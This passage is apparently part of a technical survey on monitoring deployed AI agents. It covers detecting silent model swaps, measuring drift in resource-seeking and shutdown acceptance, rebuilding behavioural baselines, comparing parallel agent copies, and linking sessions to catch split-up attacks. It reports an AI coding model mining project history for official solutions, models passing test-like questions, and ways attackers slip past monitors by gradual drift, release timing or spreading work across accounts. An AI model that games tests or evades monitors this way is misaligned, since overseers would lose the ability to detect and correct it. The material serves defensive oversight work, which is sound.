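*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, starts from the problem that honest providers choose different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own default prompts, usually without documenting any of it. An unchanged model can therefore produce any of a set of output distributions, and an endpoint should pass if its replies fit any of them.

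Their method scores each reply by how surprising it is to the genuine model. A token's surprisal s is minus the logarithm of its probability. At each position, the model's own probabilities also give the surprisal to expect, H, and its variance, σ². For a whole reply at temperature T, the score is

z(T) = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

This works like the z-score of an employee's file count, except that the model supplies the average and the standard deviation. The software then picks the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch are centered on zero. That removes most of the effect of a provider's settings, because those settings make all the replies slightly more surprising or all slightly less. If a substitute model answers a few of the requests, a few replies will still be very surprising, so the software counts the replies with z above 3.

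The auditor sets the alarm threshold by running the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For each combination, the auditor finds the count that 95% of honest audits do not exceed, then uses the largest of these counts as the threshold. In the experiments, the threshold was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. They relied on the providers' descriptions and a short test to judge that none of these endpoints had substituted another model, so they could have missed a well-hidden substitution. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the method raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in provider charges and used a few minutes of local GPU time.

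In the main comparison, the rank-based test detected none of the 10% substitutions when its threshold had to cover the same range of legitimate settings. The researchers' own method raised false alarms on the Qwen developer's endpoint 27% of the time when they left repetition penalties out of those settings.

The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. On long replies from the developer's own platform, the method almost never detected it, even when Qwen3.6-27B answered a quarter of the requests. This is the most worrying result for operators, because an ordinary update also swaps one release for a neighboring one. However, the experiments did not include complete replacement, which might be easier to detect.

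None of this helps with closed models such as Claude or GPT, because no outsider has a trusted copy.

### Measuring a change in tendencies

An operator who learns that the model has changed still does not know whether, for example, it has become more willing to take access it does not need. Kaplan's October 2026 paper describes how to measure such tendencies with known precision, by a method that requires only the ability to ask the model questions.

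The test uses a fixed set of questions, and another language model classifies the answers. Thirty questions, each in six wordings, test whether the model declines chances to gain more resources or access than the task needs. Thirty more test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Another 35 are plainly harmful requests that it should refuse. The score for each group is the percentage of good answers.

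In what Kaplan calls the null test, each model answers every question twice. Both sets of answers come from the same model, so any difference between them is noise. On the questions about resources and access, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

The noise determines the smallest change the instrument can reliably detect. For a test at the 5% level that should catch a real change 80% of the time, this minimum is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). It was about 3 points for a model that almost always gave the good answer, and about 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving the minimum takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would hardly help, because most of the noise comes from the tested models.

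When the instrument detects no change, Kaplan reports how large an undetected change could be. One comparison, for example, shows no drift beyond 3 points in either direction. That is much more useful to an operator than "no significant difference", which could also result from asking too few questions.

Kaplan tested whether the instrument responds to real changes by making changes of known strength. He fine-tuned two models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. The table shows how many percentage points the rate of good answers on resources and access fell, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

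| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B (does not reason) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

Qwen seemed unaffected with reasoning on until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, although the 4.7-point shift at 25% is within the noise. Measurements of the model's internal activity also shifted steadily, so the training had clearly changed the model, and reasoning had kept the change from showing in its answers.

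In a separate experiment at the 75% level, allowing even 256 tokens of reasoning, often too few for the model to finish its thought, reduced the shift from 21 points to 5. The model does not seem to have been hiding bad intentions, since less than 2% of its replies combined misaligned reasoning with a good answer. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning gives its original safety training a chance to take effect.

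Operators and providers adjust an agent's reasoning effort to save time and money, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. An operator who tests only at the current setting may approve a model that behaves worse at a lower one. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

The experiment used only two small models and deliberate fine-tuning, and it did not test any update by a provider. It is unknown whether reasoning hides drift in large models as it did in these. The questions were in chat form and looked like tests, with an average rating of 6 out of 7 for being test-like, so a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass. Readings of an unmodified model also differed by up to about 3 points between servers. An operator should take the two null samples on different days, because samples a minute apart may miss some of the ordinary variation.

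### A different model, different answers, different conduct

A monitor can detect a change in the served model, in the model's answers, or in how the agent behaves in the operator's own work. A change in one of these does not imply a change in the next.

A log-probability test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, a change too small for any user to notice. The weights of Kaplan's Qwen model at the 75% level had changed substantially, but with reasoning on, its answers to the questions were indistinguishable from its earlier ones.

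Answers can also differ in ways that don't affect an agent's work. In the live tests by Zhu and colleagues, an older method that compares text character by character flagged one provider in every trial because the provider left out the space at the start of each reply. The missing space probably wouldn't affect an agent that extracts totals from invoices.

Inferring unchanged conduct from unchanged answers is just as risky. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat during training. Further safety training made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. In the Claude Code case, conduct changed even though the model service had not.

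So an operator needs evidence from each level. An hourly one-token check uses few enough tokens to leave running. When it raises an alarm, the operator can run a fixed set of the agent's own tasks, in the real harness but with test data, and measure how far the traces diverge from earlier ones, as in the split-half check. Those tasks should also run on a schedule, because the one-token check cannot detect changes in the harness. If the agent's behavior has shifted, the operator needs to replace the baseline.

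Live sessions can serve the same purpose if there are enough of them. To detect a change in the rate of some behavior from p₁ to p₂, with the same 80% chance and 5% level as Kaplan's instrument, the number of independent sessions needed before and after is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.84 is 2.8 squared. Suppose the invoice agent asks a person for approval in 20% of sessions, and a new model lowers this to 15%. Detecting the drop takes about 900 sessions on each side of the change. That is less than half a day's work for an agent with 2,000 sessions a day, but 18 days' work for one with 50.

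Partial rerouting is much harder to detect this way. If only 10% of sessions run on the new model, the overall rate falls from 20% to 19.5%, and the operator needs about 99,000 sessions on each side to detect the drop. Even the busy agent would take seven weeks to collect that many, longer than either of Anthropic's 2025 bugs lasted.

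## Replacing the baseline after a change of model, prompt or tools

An operator who knows that a configuration has changed can keep the old baseline, let it adapt gradually, rescale it, or discard it and build a new one. The choice can differ between measures. If a new model takes twice as many steps per session but contacts no new destinations, the old list of destinations is still valid but the old step count no longer is.

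| Choice | Evidence that justifies it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Old and new versions differ on this measure no more than two runs of the old version do | A small test misses a real shift |
| Adapt gradually | The agent's work is changing slowly and its configuration is not | The baseline absorbs slow misbehavior |
| Rescale | The average and the spread have changed by the same factor on every type of task | The factor is wrong for some tasks |
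| Rebuild | The pattern has changed, for example through new tools or a new order of steps | There is little data at first, and early misbehavior becomes normal |

Multiplying every measure in an old baseline by the same factor will rarely produce an accurate new one. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, compared runs of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at several reasoning settings on the same 110 tasks. Between the low and extra-high settings, the average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4, a factor of 1.74. The share of actions that read files barely changed, from 23.2% to 25.2%. But the share of runs in which the agent inspected its changes after its last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%, far above the 22% that multiplying by 1.74 would have predicted.

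Gradual adaptation handles sudden changes badly because the baseline mixes old and new behavior for weeks, as it does with the 90-day window in Sharif's draft. Suppose the baseline moves 5% of the way toward each new day's average. If the model changes again after three weeks, a third of the baseline still comes from the model two versions back.

### Suspending the agent until it has a new baseline

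The strictest option is to stop the agent until a new baseline is ready. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes this for banks and other financial institutions. When a provider releases a new version of the model, the institution suspends the agent, invalidates its baseline and clears the buffer of recent live sessions. It then repeats the agent's validation tests, builds a new baseline and alert threshold from them, and reinstates the agent only if it passes. Agents in the top two of three risk tiers get no waiver. A changed system prompt also requires revalidation, and the agent stops if the hash of its running prompt does not match the registered hash.

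The baseline in this scheme summarises the agent's written reasoning as a list of numbers. It needs 500 validation samples for agents in the highest risk tier, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest, and people must review at least a tenth of the samples.

Keeping the agent offline until the new baseline is ready prevents it from working under a baseline that describes a different model. But if each test session takes ten minutes and 20 can run at once, 500 sessions take just over four hours, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of 50 samples needs more than eight hours. The agent is therefore offline for at least a working day per change. That is bearable if the model changes every three weeks, but with two prompt edits a week the agent would be offline for two working days in five.

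An operator can avoid most of the downtime by running the old version while validating the new one, as long as the provider still offers both. Suspending the agent makes more sense when the provider has replaced the model in place and the agent can do serious damage. For less dangerous agents, narrower permissions and more human review may be enough until the new baseline is ready. The procedure also depends on the institution learning of the change. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest checking the provider's listed version every hour for the riskiest agents, but this would not reveal a silent update.

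Nobody has shown that the procedure works in practice. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents, using random vectors in place of a language model's reasoning. The simulation included a failed validation and drifting agents, but no change of model version.

The simulation exposed an easy mistake in setting a new threshold, which is to ignore the sizes of the samples being compared. Suppose one splits 500 validation samples into halves and raises an alert when live behavior is further from the baseline than the halves usually are from each other. If the live window holds only 100 sessions, it is noisier than either half, so the threshold is too low. For an unchanged agent, the expected squared distance is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 between the halves, and to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 between the baseline and the live window. In the simulation, a threshold meant to flag 5% of unchanged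 agents flagged about 90% of those in the top tier. The remedy is to draw many pairs of random samples from the validation data with replacement, one of 500 and one of 100, and set the threshold from the distances within each pair. The same correction applies to a threshold taken from the split-half check described earlier.

### Running both versions on the same tasks

The operator can run the old and new configurations on the same tasks to find out which parts of the baseline still hold. Using the same tasks keeps differences in the work from affecting the comparison. The new version can also process copies of live requests, provided its tool calls go to a simulated system so that it doesn't, for example, pay an invoice the old version has already paid.

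The simplest comparison looks at what each version decided to do. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a statistic for this, the outcome-change rate:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the outcome a version chooses for it, such as answering, declining, escalating to a person or authorising an action. The operator estimates D as the share of test requests on which the two versions choose differently.

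Suppose both versions of the invoice agent process the same 400 requests. The old version asks a person for approval in 78 cases. The new version goes ahead without asking in 30 of those, and asks in 8 cases where the old one went ahead. All the other outcomes match, so the outcome-change rate is 38/400, or 9.5%.

An operator can't judge how much of the difference between the old and new versions comes from the change until they run the old version a second time. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses on 45 hard programming tasks. Switching harnesses changed the pass-or-fail result on a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness also changed it on 13%.

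If a rerun of the old invoice agent changes 7% of outcomes, a new version that changes 9.5% looks unremarkable. The direction of the changes is more informative. In a rerun, about as many cases should switch from asking for approval to not asking as the other way. With the new version, 30 cases stopped asking and 8 started, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about once in 2,000 comparisons. The new version asks for approval in 14% of cases, down from 19.5%. Someone should read the 30 cases to see whether the old agent was asking needlessly or the new one is taking risks.

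Using the same tasks for both versions also reduces the amount of data needed. To detect a drop of this size reliably from unrelated live sessions, the operator would need about 700 sessions before the change and 700 after it. About 240 tasks are enough if both versions run each one.

Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a fixed set of requests, which makes releases comparable, and on a fresh set that reflects how the work has changed. They have not tested the statistic D, and they point out that it misses any change in content when the type of outcome stays the same. For example, if both versions pay an invoice but the new one pays the wrong supplier, D shows no change.

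### Comparing traces when the results look the same

Two agents can also reach equally good results in different ways. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of configurations that used the same harness and had success rates on programming tasks within one percentage point of each other. They used six measures, including the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring and the number of tests run. At least three measures differed clearly in 96.7% of pairs. When they split repeated runs of a single configuration into halves and compared them, at least three measures differed clearly 0.8% of the time. An operator who checks only the success rate after an update could therefore keep a baseline that no longer describes how the agent works.

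*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a tool for detecting regressions, which are things that worked before an update and fail after it. The tool compares traces as well as results and gives one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. If an agent must succeed 90% of the time and succeeds in 19 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 99%, so the verdict should be inconclusive.

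To get more information from each trial, the tool turns the trace into a short list of numbers describing features such as tool use and the structure of the steps. It then compares the average lists of the two versions with a statistic called Hotelling's T²:

T² = n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × D²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of trials and D is now the Mahalanobis distance between the averages. With 20 trials of each version, T² is ten times the squared distance. Several small shifts that would be insignificant separately can add up to a clear difference.

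The experiments used 7,605 trials with five models and cost $227. Across shopping, customer-support and coding tasks, trace comparison had a reported detection rate of 86% for behavioral changes, with about 20 trials per check. Pass/fail tests detected no changes because every model passed every time. Bhardwaj had not yet run the planned experiments with deliberately introduced regressions, so it is unclear how many of the detected differences mattered. The tasks were also very small, with trials averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model.

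The tool's cheapest mode had a reported cost of zero because it reused stored traces. A new version has no stored traces, so testing it requires live runs, as Bhardwaj acknowledges. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, one check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

### Testing against a written contract

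Trace comparison shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is acceptable. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests defining what is acceptable in advance in a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements. For a coding assistant, the contract might require more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, all JSON output to be correctly formatted, and no security violations. The operator tests each category separately because an improvement in one could otherwise hide a failure in another. Any failure triggers a review before the update goes live.

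Chishti and colleagues tested 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times by hand through the web interface. Database and authentication code stayed mostly stable, while tasks with structured output varied most. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Either change could break a program that reads the output, even if the answer is correct.

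The researchers also report that Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed one. They take this as a sign of a silent update. Ordinary variation is at least as plausible, since some prompts passed in one run and failed in another anyway. Five runs are far too few to enforce a 100% requirement, because an agent that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all five. The researchers call their work exploratory, and they tested replies to single prompts instead of agents using tools.

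### Which cases an update will break

If an operator could predict which cases an update will break, they could test only those. Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for a way to make this prediction in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied "negative flips", questions that the old model answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. These occur even when the new model is better overall. For five updates tested on one coding benchmark, the old model had solved between 121 and 296 tasks, and the new one failed between 17 and 40 of those.

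The candidate signals included the new model's confidence in its answer and how much the probability of the same text changed between versions. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. Changes in probability helped more often on code and harder maths, but not for every update. Combining signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone. The broken cases were not simply those that had been difficult for the old model.

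Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, the errors fixed by using the old model were largely or wholly offset by the loss of correct answers from the new one. The models were small, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none worked as agents. The risk signals also require access to probabilities or internal states that many providers withhold.

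Until someone finds a better signal for choosing test cases, an operator should test every case where a mistake would be severe and choose the rest at random within each type of task. Even if a random sample of 300 cases shows no regressions, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the regression rate at about 1%, which could still break some of a busy agent's sessions every day. It is therefore safer to give the new version a small share of live work first.

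### Prompts, settings, harnesses and memory

A baseline can also become outdated while the model stays the same. For example, when Lugoloobi and colleagues added a fixed procedure to their shopping agents' prompts, the old behavioral profile became nearly useless.

A new harness can change an agent's apparent behavior just by offering different tools. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with a dedicated editing tool in a general-purpose harness, and 92.4% in Claude Code. For file reading, the shares were 5.5% and 90.5%. A baseline of tool names would show a large change in behavior, although the agent was still reading and editing files.

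A baseline can remain usable after a tool is renamed or replaced if it is built on general actions, such as "search" or "edit", and software translates each tool call into one of them. The translation is imperfect. One such program agreed with the consensus of six language models on 82.4% of the main action types in the test sample. For security, the operator should also keep the original tool names and arguments, since "edit" could describe either a harmless correction or a change to a password file.

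Harness changes can also affect results. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a change that shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a small context window of 20,480 tokens, the change raised the number of programming tasks the same model solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses with two models and found a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task. Each harness also had its own pattern of failures, which recurred with both models. The baseline for errors and token use therefore needs rebuilding after a change of harness, even if the model stays the same.

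Harnesses also change often. Liu and Han cite research by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who found that popular ones have more than two releases a day. Over 35 consecutive releases of one harness, token use nearly doubled with no significant gain in results. An operator who accepted every release automatically could have seen the volume baseline fail while every success test looked normal. It makes sense to keep the harness at one version and test updates in batches.

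A new tool usually requires less work. If the invoice agent gains a currency converter, the operator can add that tool and its one destination to the baseline and leave the rest unchanged. The other measures will probably still shift somewhat, because calls to the converter may replace web searches or manual calculations.

Memory is harder to manage because it can change after every session without a new release. Abbas and colleagues recommend keeping fast-changing knowledge in a store outside the model, where people can correct or delete it, and recording each entry's source. They don't measure how accumulated memory changes behavior.

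An operator can measure how the memory store affects an agent's behavior by running the same tasks with an empty store, the last approved copy and the current store, keeping everything else fixed. If the agent behaves oddly only with the current store, the operator can remove half of the new entries, rerun the tasks to see which half is responsible, and repeat with that half. If a single entry is responsible, six rounds are enough to find it among 64, although each round needs several runs to separate the effect from ordinary variation.

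### How an adaptive baseline absorbs misbehavior

A baseline that updates itself saves the work of replacing it after each change, but it cannot distinguish a legitimate change from misbehavior that continues long enough. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) argue that persistent suspicious activity gradually becomes statistically normal, which they call "baseline normalisation". They base this argument on earlier research, and their own experiment on login activity does not isolate the effect.

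For example, suppose an agent sends out 100 MB a day and the monitor raises an alert at 30 MB above the baseline. Each day, the baseline moves 10% of the way toward the latest total. An attacker then starts stealing data, raising the total by 1 MB each day. The baseline rises too, and the gap between it and the total settles at 1/0.1 = 10 MB, well below the threshold. After 200 days the agent is sending 300 MB a day and, apart from random spikes, has never triggered an alert. With a fixed baseline, the monitor would have raised one after about a month.

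Replacing the baseline at every release can have the same effect in larger steps. Suppose the share of sessions in which the invoice agent asks for approval falls by one percentage point with each release. A test with a few hundred tasks will probably miss each step, but after ten releases the rate will have fallen from 20% to 10%. To catch this, the operator should compare each new version with the first approved one as well as with its predecessor. Providers retire old models, so the operator needs to save traces from at least two runs of the reference tasks while the first approved version is still available.

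An adaptive baseline is still useful for slow changes in the work, such as a growing number of suppliers, but it needs a fixed reference beside it and a limit on how far it can move before a person has to approve the change. Some measures, such as which recipients the agent pays, should not adapt automatically, since paying a new recipient for a month does not make that recipient safe.

### Deployment records and coinciding updates

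To decide whether to accept a shift, the operator needs to know what changed and when. The configuration records described earlier cover most of this. A deployment record should add any change of memory policy and who approved each change. Before the release, the team should also record which measures it expects to rise or fall, because almost any shift is easy to explain afterwards.

Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, proposes checking whether a shift in behavior coincides with a recorded change, whether the agent's other habits remain the same, and whether its use of computing resources is still within the usual range. Hirschberg is the technology chief of ARMO, which sells agent monitoring, and gives no test results for the method, but the examples are sensible. In one, an agent responds 40% more slowly after a model update and looks up fewer articles, which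 is an expected change because its destinations and credentials stay the same. In another, an agent starts using a cloud role (a set of permissions) that it has never used before, two hours after a prompt revision. The timing fits, but a prompt revision does not normally require new permissions, so someone should investigate.

When releases are more frequent, the fact that a shift in behavior follows a release is weaker evidence that the release caused it. Suppose a team attributes any shift within 24 hours after a release to that release. It will wrongly excuse about one in seven unrelated shifts if it releases weekly, and all of them if it releases daily. An attacker who knows the schedule can also time an attack to follow a release.

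An update can also cause a harmful shift. If a new model asks for approval less often, the deployment record correctly explains the drop, but the agent may still be approving payments it should have questioned.

If the record doesn't show whether the update caused a shift in behavior, the operator can run the old and new configurations on the same clean test tasks. If only the new one reproduces the shift, the update is probably responsible, and the operator can decide whether the new behavior is acceptable. If neither does, the cause may be something in the live sessions, such as different work, a changed memory store or a malicious document. The operator should then keep those sessions out of the new baseline until someone has found the cause.

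## Comparing parallel instances and linking separate sessions

An up-to-date baseline can still miss a misbehaving copy if the monitor applies it to the combined activity of all copies. This happens easily when hundreds of copies share a credential, because most UEBA features describe the account rather than each copy.

### What a shared credential hides

Impossible-travel alerts are the first to lose their value, since 500 copies of an agent may use one account from three data centres all day. Totals also become less informative, because they vary with the number of copies.

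Suppose each of the 500 copies reads about 20 customer records an hour, with a standard deviation of 5 between copies. A malicious document then makes one copy read 100. The hourly total rises by 0.8%, from 10,000 to 10,080, the same increase that four more copies would cause. The extra 80 records would not stand out, because chance differences between copies give the total a standard deviation of about 112 (5 × √500). Compared with the other copies, however, the misbehaving one has a z-score of (100 − 20) / 5 = 16.

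To make this comparison, the operator needs logs that distinguish between the copies. The harness tracks which session made each request, but the database receiving it may record only the credential. If the harness attaches the session identifier to every request, the database can log both. This also helps expose someone using a stolen credential whose requests match no session.

Sharing among copies distorts novelty scores less than it distorts totals. If no copy has contacted an address before, the first connection to it is new no matter how many copies are running.

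### Copies as a peer group

An operator knows exactly which copies of an AI agent share a configuration hash, whereas user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) software has to infer which employees are peers. Copies with the same hash are also usually much more alike than colleagues are.

As with a baseline, the monitor should compare only copies doing the same type of task. It should also divide each count by the number of items in the task, since a copy handling a supplier with 90 invoices will read more records than one handling a supplier with five.

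Peer comparison requires no history. An hour after a new model goes live, the monitor has no baseline for it but can already compare 500 copies of it with each other. This comparison cannot show whether behavior common to all the copies is acceptable. To judge that, the monitor needs an outside reference, such as the agent's declared role.

If the monitor includes a copy in the average and standard deviation it uses to score that copy, an extreme value inflates both, which can hide outliers in small groups. In a group of n copies, no z-score can then exceed (n − 1) / √n. For ten copies the limit is 2.85, so a threshold of 3 would never produce an alert, even if one copy read a million records. Comparing each copy only with the others removes this limit.

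Large groups have the opposite problem, because some copy always looks odd by chance. If 1% of harmless copies exceed the threshold each hour, 500 copies produce about five false alerts an hour. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alert in a given hour at 5%, each copy's chance of a false alert must be limited to 0.05 / 500, or 0.01%. With normally distributed counts, this raises the threshold from about 2.3 standard deviations to 3.7. Checking ten features per copy raises it to about 4.3.

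The copy at z = 16 is far above these thresholds, but real counts may not follow the normal distribution that far from the average. A safer method is to record the highest score among all copies in each past hour and set the threshold at the level that only 5% of those hours exceeded. This method doesn't assume a particular distribution, but it requires some history and would still give about one false alert a day.

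Bonferroni's correction is also poor at finding several copies that are each slightly odd. Suppose ten copies have all read the same malicious page, and each behaves in a way that a harmless copy would match or exceed only 0.1% of the time. None of them meets the 0.01% limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead sorts the copies from most to least unusual and allows the i-th copy a probability of up to

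i × q / m

where m is the number of copies and q is the share of false alarms the operator will accept among the flagged copies. The procedure finds the last copy in the list that meets its limit and flags it along with everything above it. With q = 10%, the limit for the tenth copy is 10 × 0.1 / 500 = 0.2%, so the procedure flags all ten.

### When all the copies change together

Comparing copies with one another cannot reveal a change that they all share. If an edited prompt makes every copy read 40 records instead of 20, the group average also becomes 40, so the monitor also has to compare the group's current behavior with its past behavior.

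A doubling is obvious on the first day. Small changes are harder to find, and running more copies helps less than one might expect. The variance of the fleet's daily average is roughly

σ²_day + σ²_copy / n

where σ_copy is the standard deviation between copies, n is the number of copies, and σ_day measures how much the whole fleet moves from day to day because of things all copies share, such as the mix of work. More copies reduce only the second term. Suppose σ_copy is 5 and σ_day is 1. To detect a rise from 20 to 21 records with the same reliability as Kaplan's instrument, an operator with 50 copies needs about 24 days of data before the change and 24 after it. An operator with 500 copies still needs about 17.

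Peer comparison can also miss a change that affects part of the fleet. If 150 of the 500 copies start reading 40 records, the average rises to 26 and the standard deviation to about 10.4, which gives each affected copy a z-score of only 1.3. Each has a z-score of 4 when measured against the earlier average and standard deviation, so the two comparisons are most useful together.

| Copies compared with each other | Fleet compared with its past | Where to look first |
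|---|---|---|
| One stands out | No change | That session's task and what the agent read |
| None stands out | Shifted | Updates, shared tools, shared memory, changes in the work |
| The values form two clumps | Partly shifted | Something only one clump shares, such as a server, a document or a partly released update |

In the last case, the operator also wants to know what the affected copies are doing differently. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool that compares groups of agent runs without a list of misbehaviors to look for. A language model summarises every action in general terms, and a second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The tool then places the actions on a two-dimensional map and calculates, for group g at each point p,

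Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (average of f at p over the other groups)

where f is how densely a group's actions cover that part of the map. A person then reviews actions from the areas where Δ is highest.

In one test, a coding model used 79 of its 4,006 actions to look through a project's saved history, where it could find the official solution to its task. When asked to judge one of these actions, Claude Opus 4.6 called it "a routine investigation step" until the researchers told it about the loophole. A reviewer following the tool's ranking would reach the first confirmed case after about 3 actions on average, compared with 29 in random order. Across three tests, the ranking reduced the number of actions to review by a factor of 6 to 23.

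The tool also found a previously unknown loophole of the same kind in the programming test Commit0. After the organisers closed it, the model MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each, which may be just two tasks, since all the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth. The tool could detect the loophole because MiniMax-M2.5 used it much more than the others did. If all the models had used it equally, Δ would have been zero.

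An operator can keep part of its fleet unchanged for comparison, for example by running a few copies with the last approved prompt and memory store. This doesn't help when the provider changes the model for everyone.

### Harm spread over several sessions

Peer comparison is meant to find a session that differs from the others, but sometimes each session is unremarkable and only the combination is harmful. In a campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers used its coding agent against about thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic recognised the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

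If all the sessions belong to one user, the monitor can keep a record for that user. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) starts with an expert-written list of the components each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model reads what the agent produced and marks which components it contains. The monitor combines the marks from all the user's sessions. For an attack with four components, sessions marked 1000 and 0010 combine to 1010, or two of four. Once the record contains a large enough share of an attack's components, the monitor flags the user.

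In a test with 336 scenarios, this method caught 75.0% of the attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. About 95% of each method's flags were correct.

The record never shrinks, so repeated or irrelevant sessions cannot push evidence out of it. But a security engineer who uses an agent every day for years might eventually collect all the components of an attack through legitimate work. The method also finds only attacks that someone has already broken down into components, and it fails if the attacker uses several accounts.

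### Linking sessions without knowing who is behind them

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, link sessions by content instead of by account. Their monitor processes each request as it arrives:

1. An ordinary monitor, which sees only the current session, gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The software calculates an embedding of the session so far.
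3. It compares the embedding with the centres of the existing clusters of similar sessions. The session joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores the session's text and score, leaving out exact duplicates.
5. If the request is very suspicious, or if the cluster has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads the most suspicious excerpts in the cluster together and decides whether to refuse the request.

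A cluster is suspicious enough for review when its k highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and k earlier entries each exceed a minimum. Suppose the monitor refuses single requests that score above 0.8, and reviews a cluster if its five highest scores total more than 2 and each exceeds 0.3. Requests from five different accounts score 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.35. None would be refused by itself, but their total is 2.1, so the language model reads them together. The model is instructed to treat matching evidence from different sessions as stronger than repetition within one.

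Clustering also keeps the monitor fast. With 100,000 earlier sessions in 500 clusters, it makes 500 comparisons per request instead of 100,000. The slow final step rarely runs, so about 99% of requests take hardly longer than with the ordinary monitor.

This method doesn't require an actor that lasts across sessions, because the cluster persists instead. The sessions can come from different accounts, and the agents don't need to remember anything. For stateless agents, this avoids the problem of deciding whose history a session belongs to.

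Brown and colleagues tested it by mixing attacks on cybersecurity exercises into harmless agent and web traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, and measured false positives as the share of harmless conversations with a refusal.

| Harmless traffic relative to attack traffic | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
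| 10 times | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 times | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |

In another setting with 100 times as much harmless traffic, the cluster monitor caught 85.0% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 4.30%, while the ordinary monitor had a false-positive rate of 9.01% when it caught as many. According to Brown and colleagues, the cluster monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, but the table does not show by how much because its comparisons use different false-positive rates. Real services have far more harmless traffic than any of these tests.

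Large clusters may be part of the reason. If 1% of harmless invoice sessions score above 0.3 by mistake, a cluster of 100 contains about one of these errors, but a cluster of 10,000 contains about 100, easily enough to trigger a review. This would be a particular nuisance for a company whose agents all do the same job, since most of their sessions would land in a few huge clusters. The threshold for such a cluster should depend on its size, or the monitor should count only the high scores beyond the number expected by chance.

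Six testers who could see the monitor's internal scores attacked it for two months. They found that related requests could end up in neighboring clusters, so the final version checks several nearby clusters. They also found that ambiguous old entries stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The monitor helped against ordinary repeated attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, because attackers tend to reuse variations of the same text even when they switch accounts.

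The contents of other agents' transcripts can mislead a monitor model that reads them, so its instructions are to treat everything in them as untrusted data. When testers tried to mislead the monitor through the transcripts, it caught them in 528 of 644 sessions (82%).

### How much should the reviewing model read?

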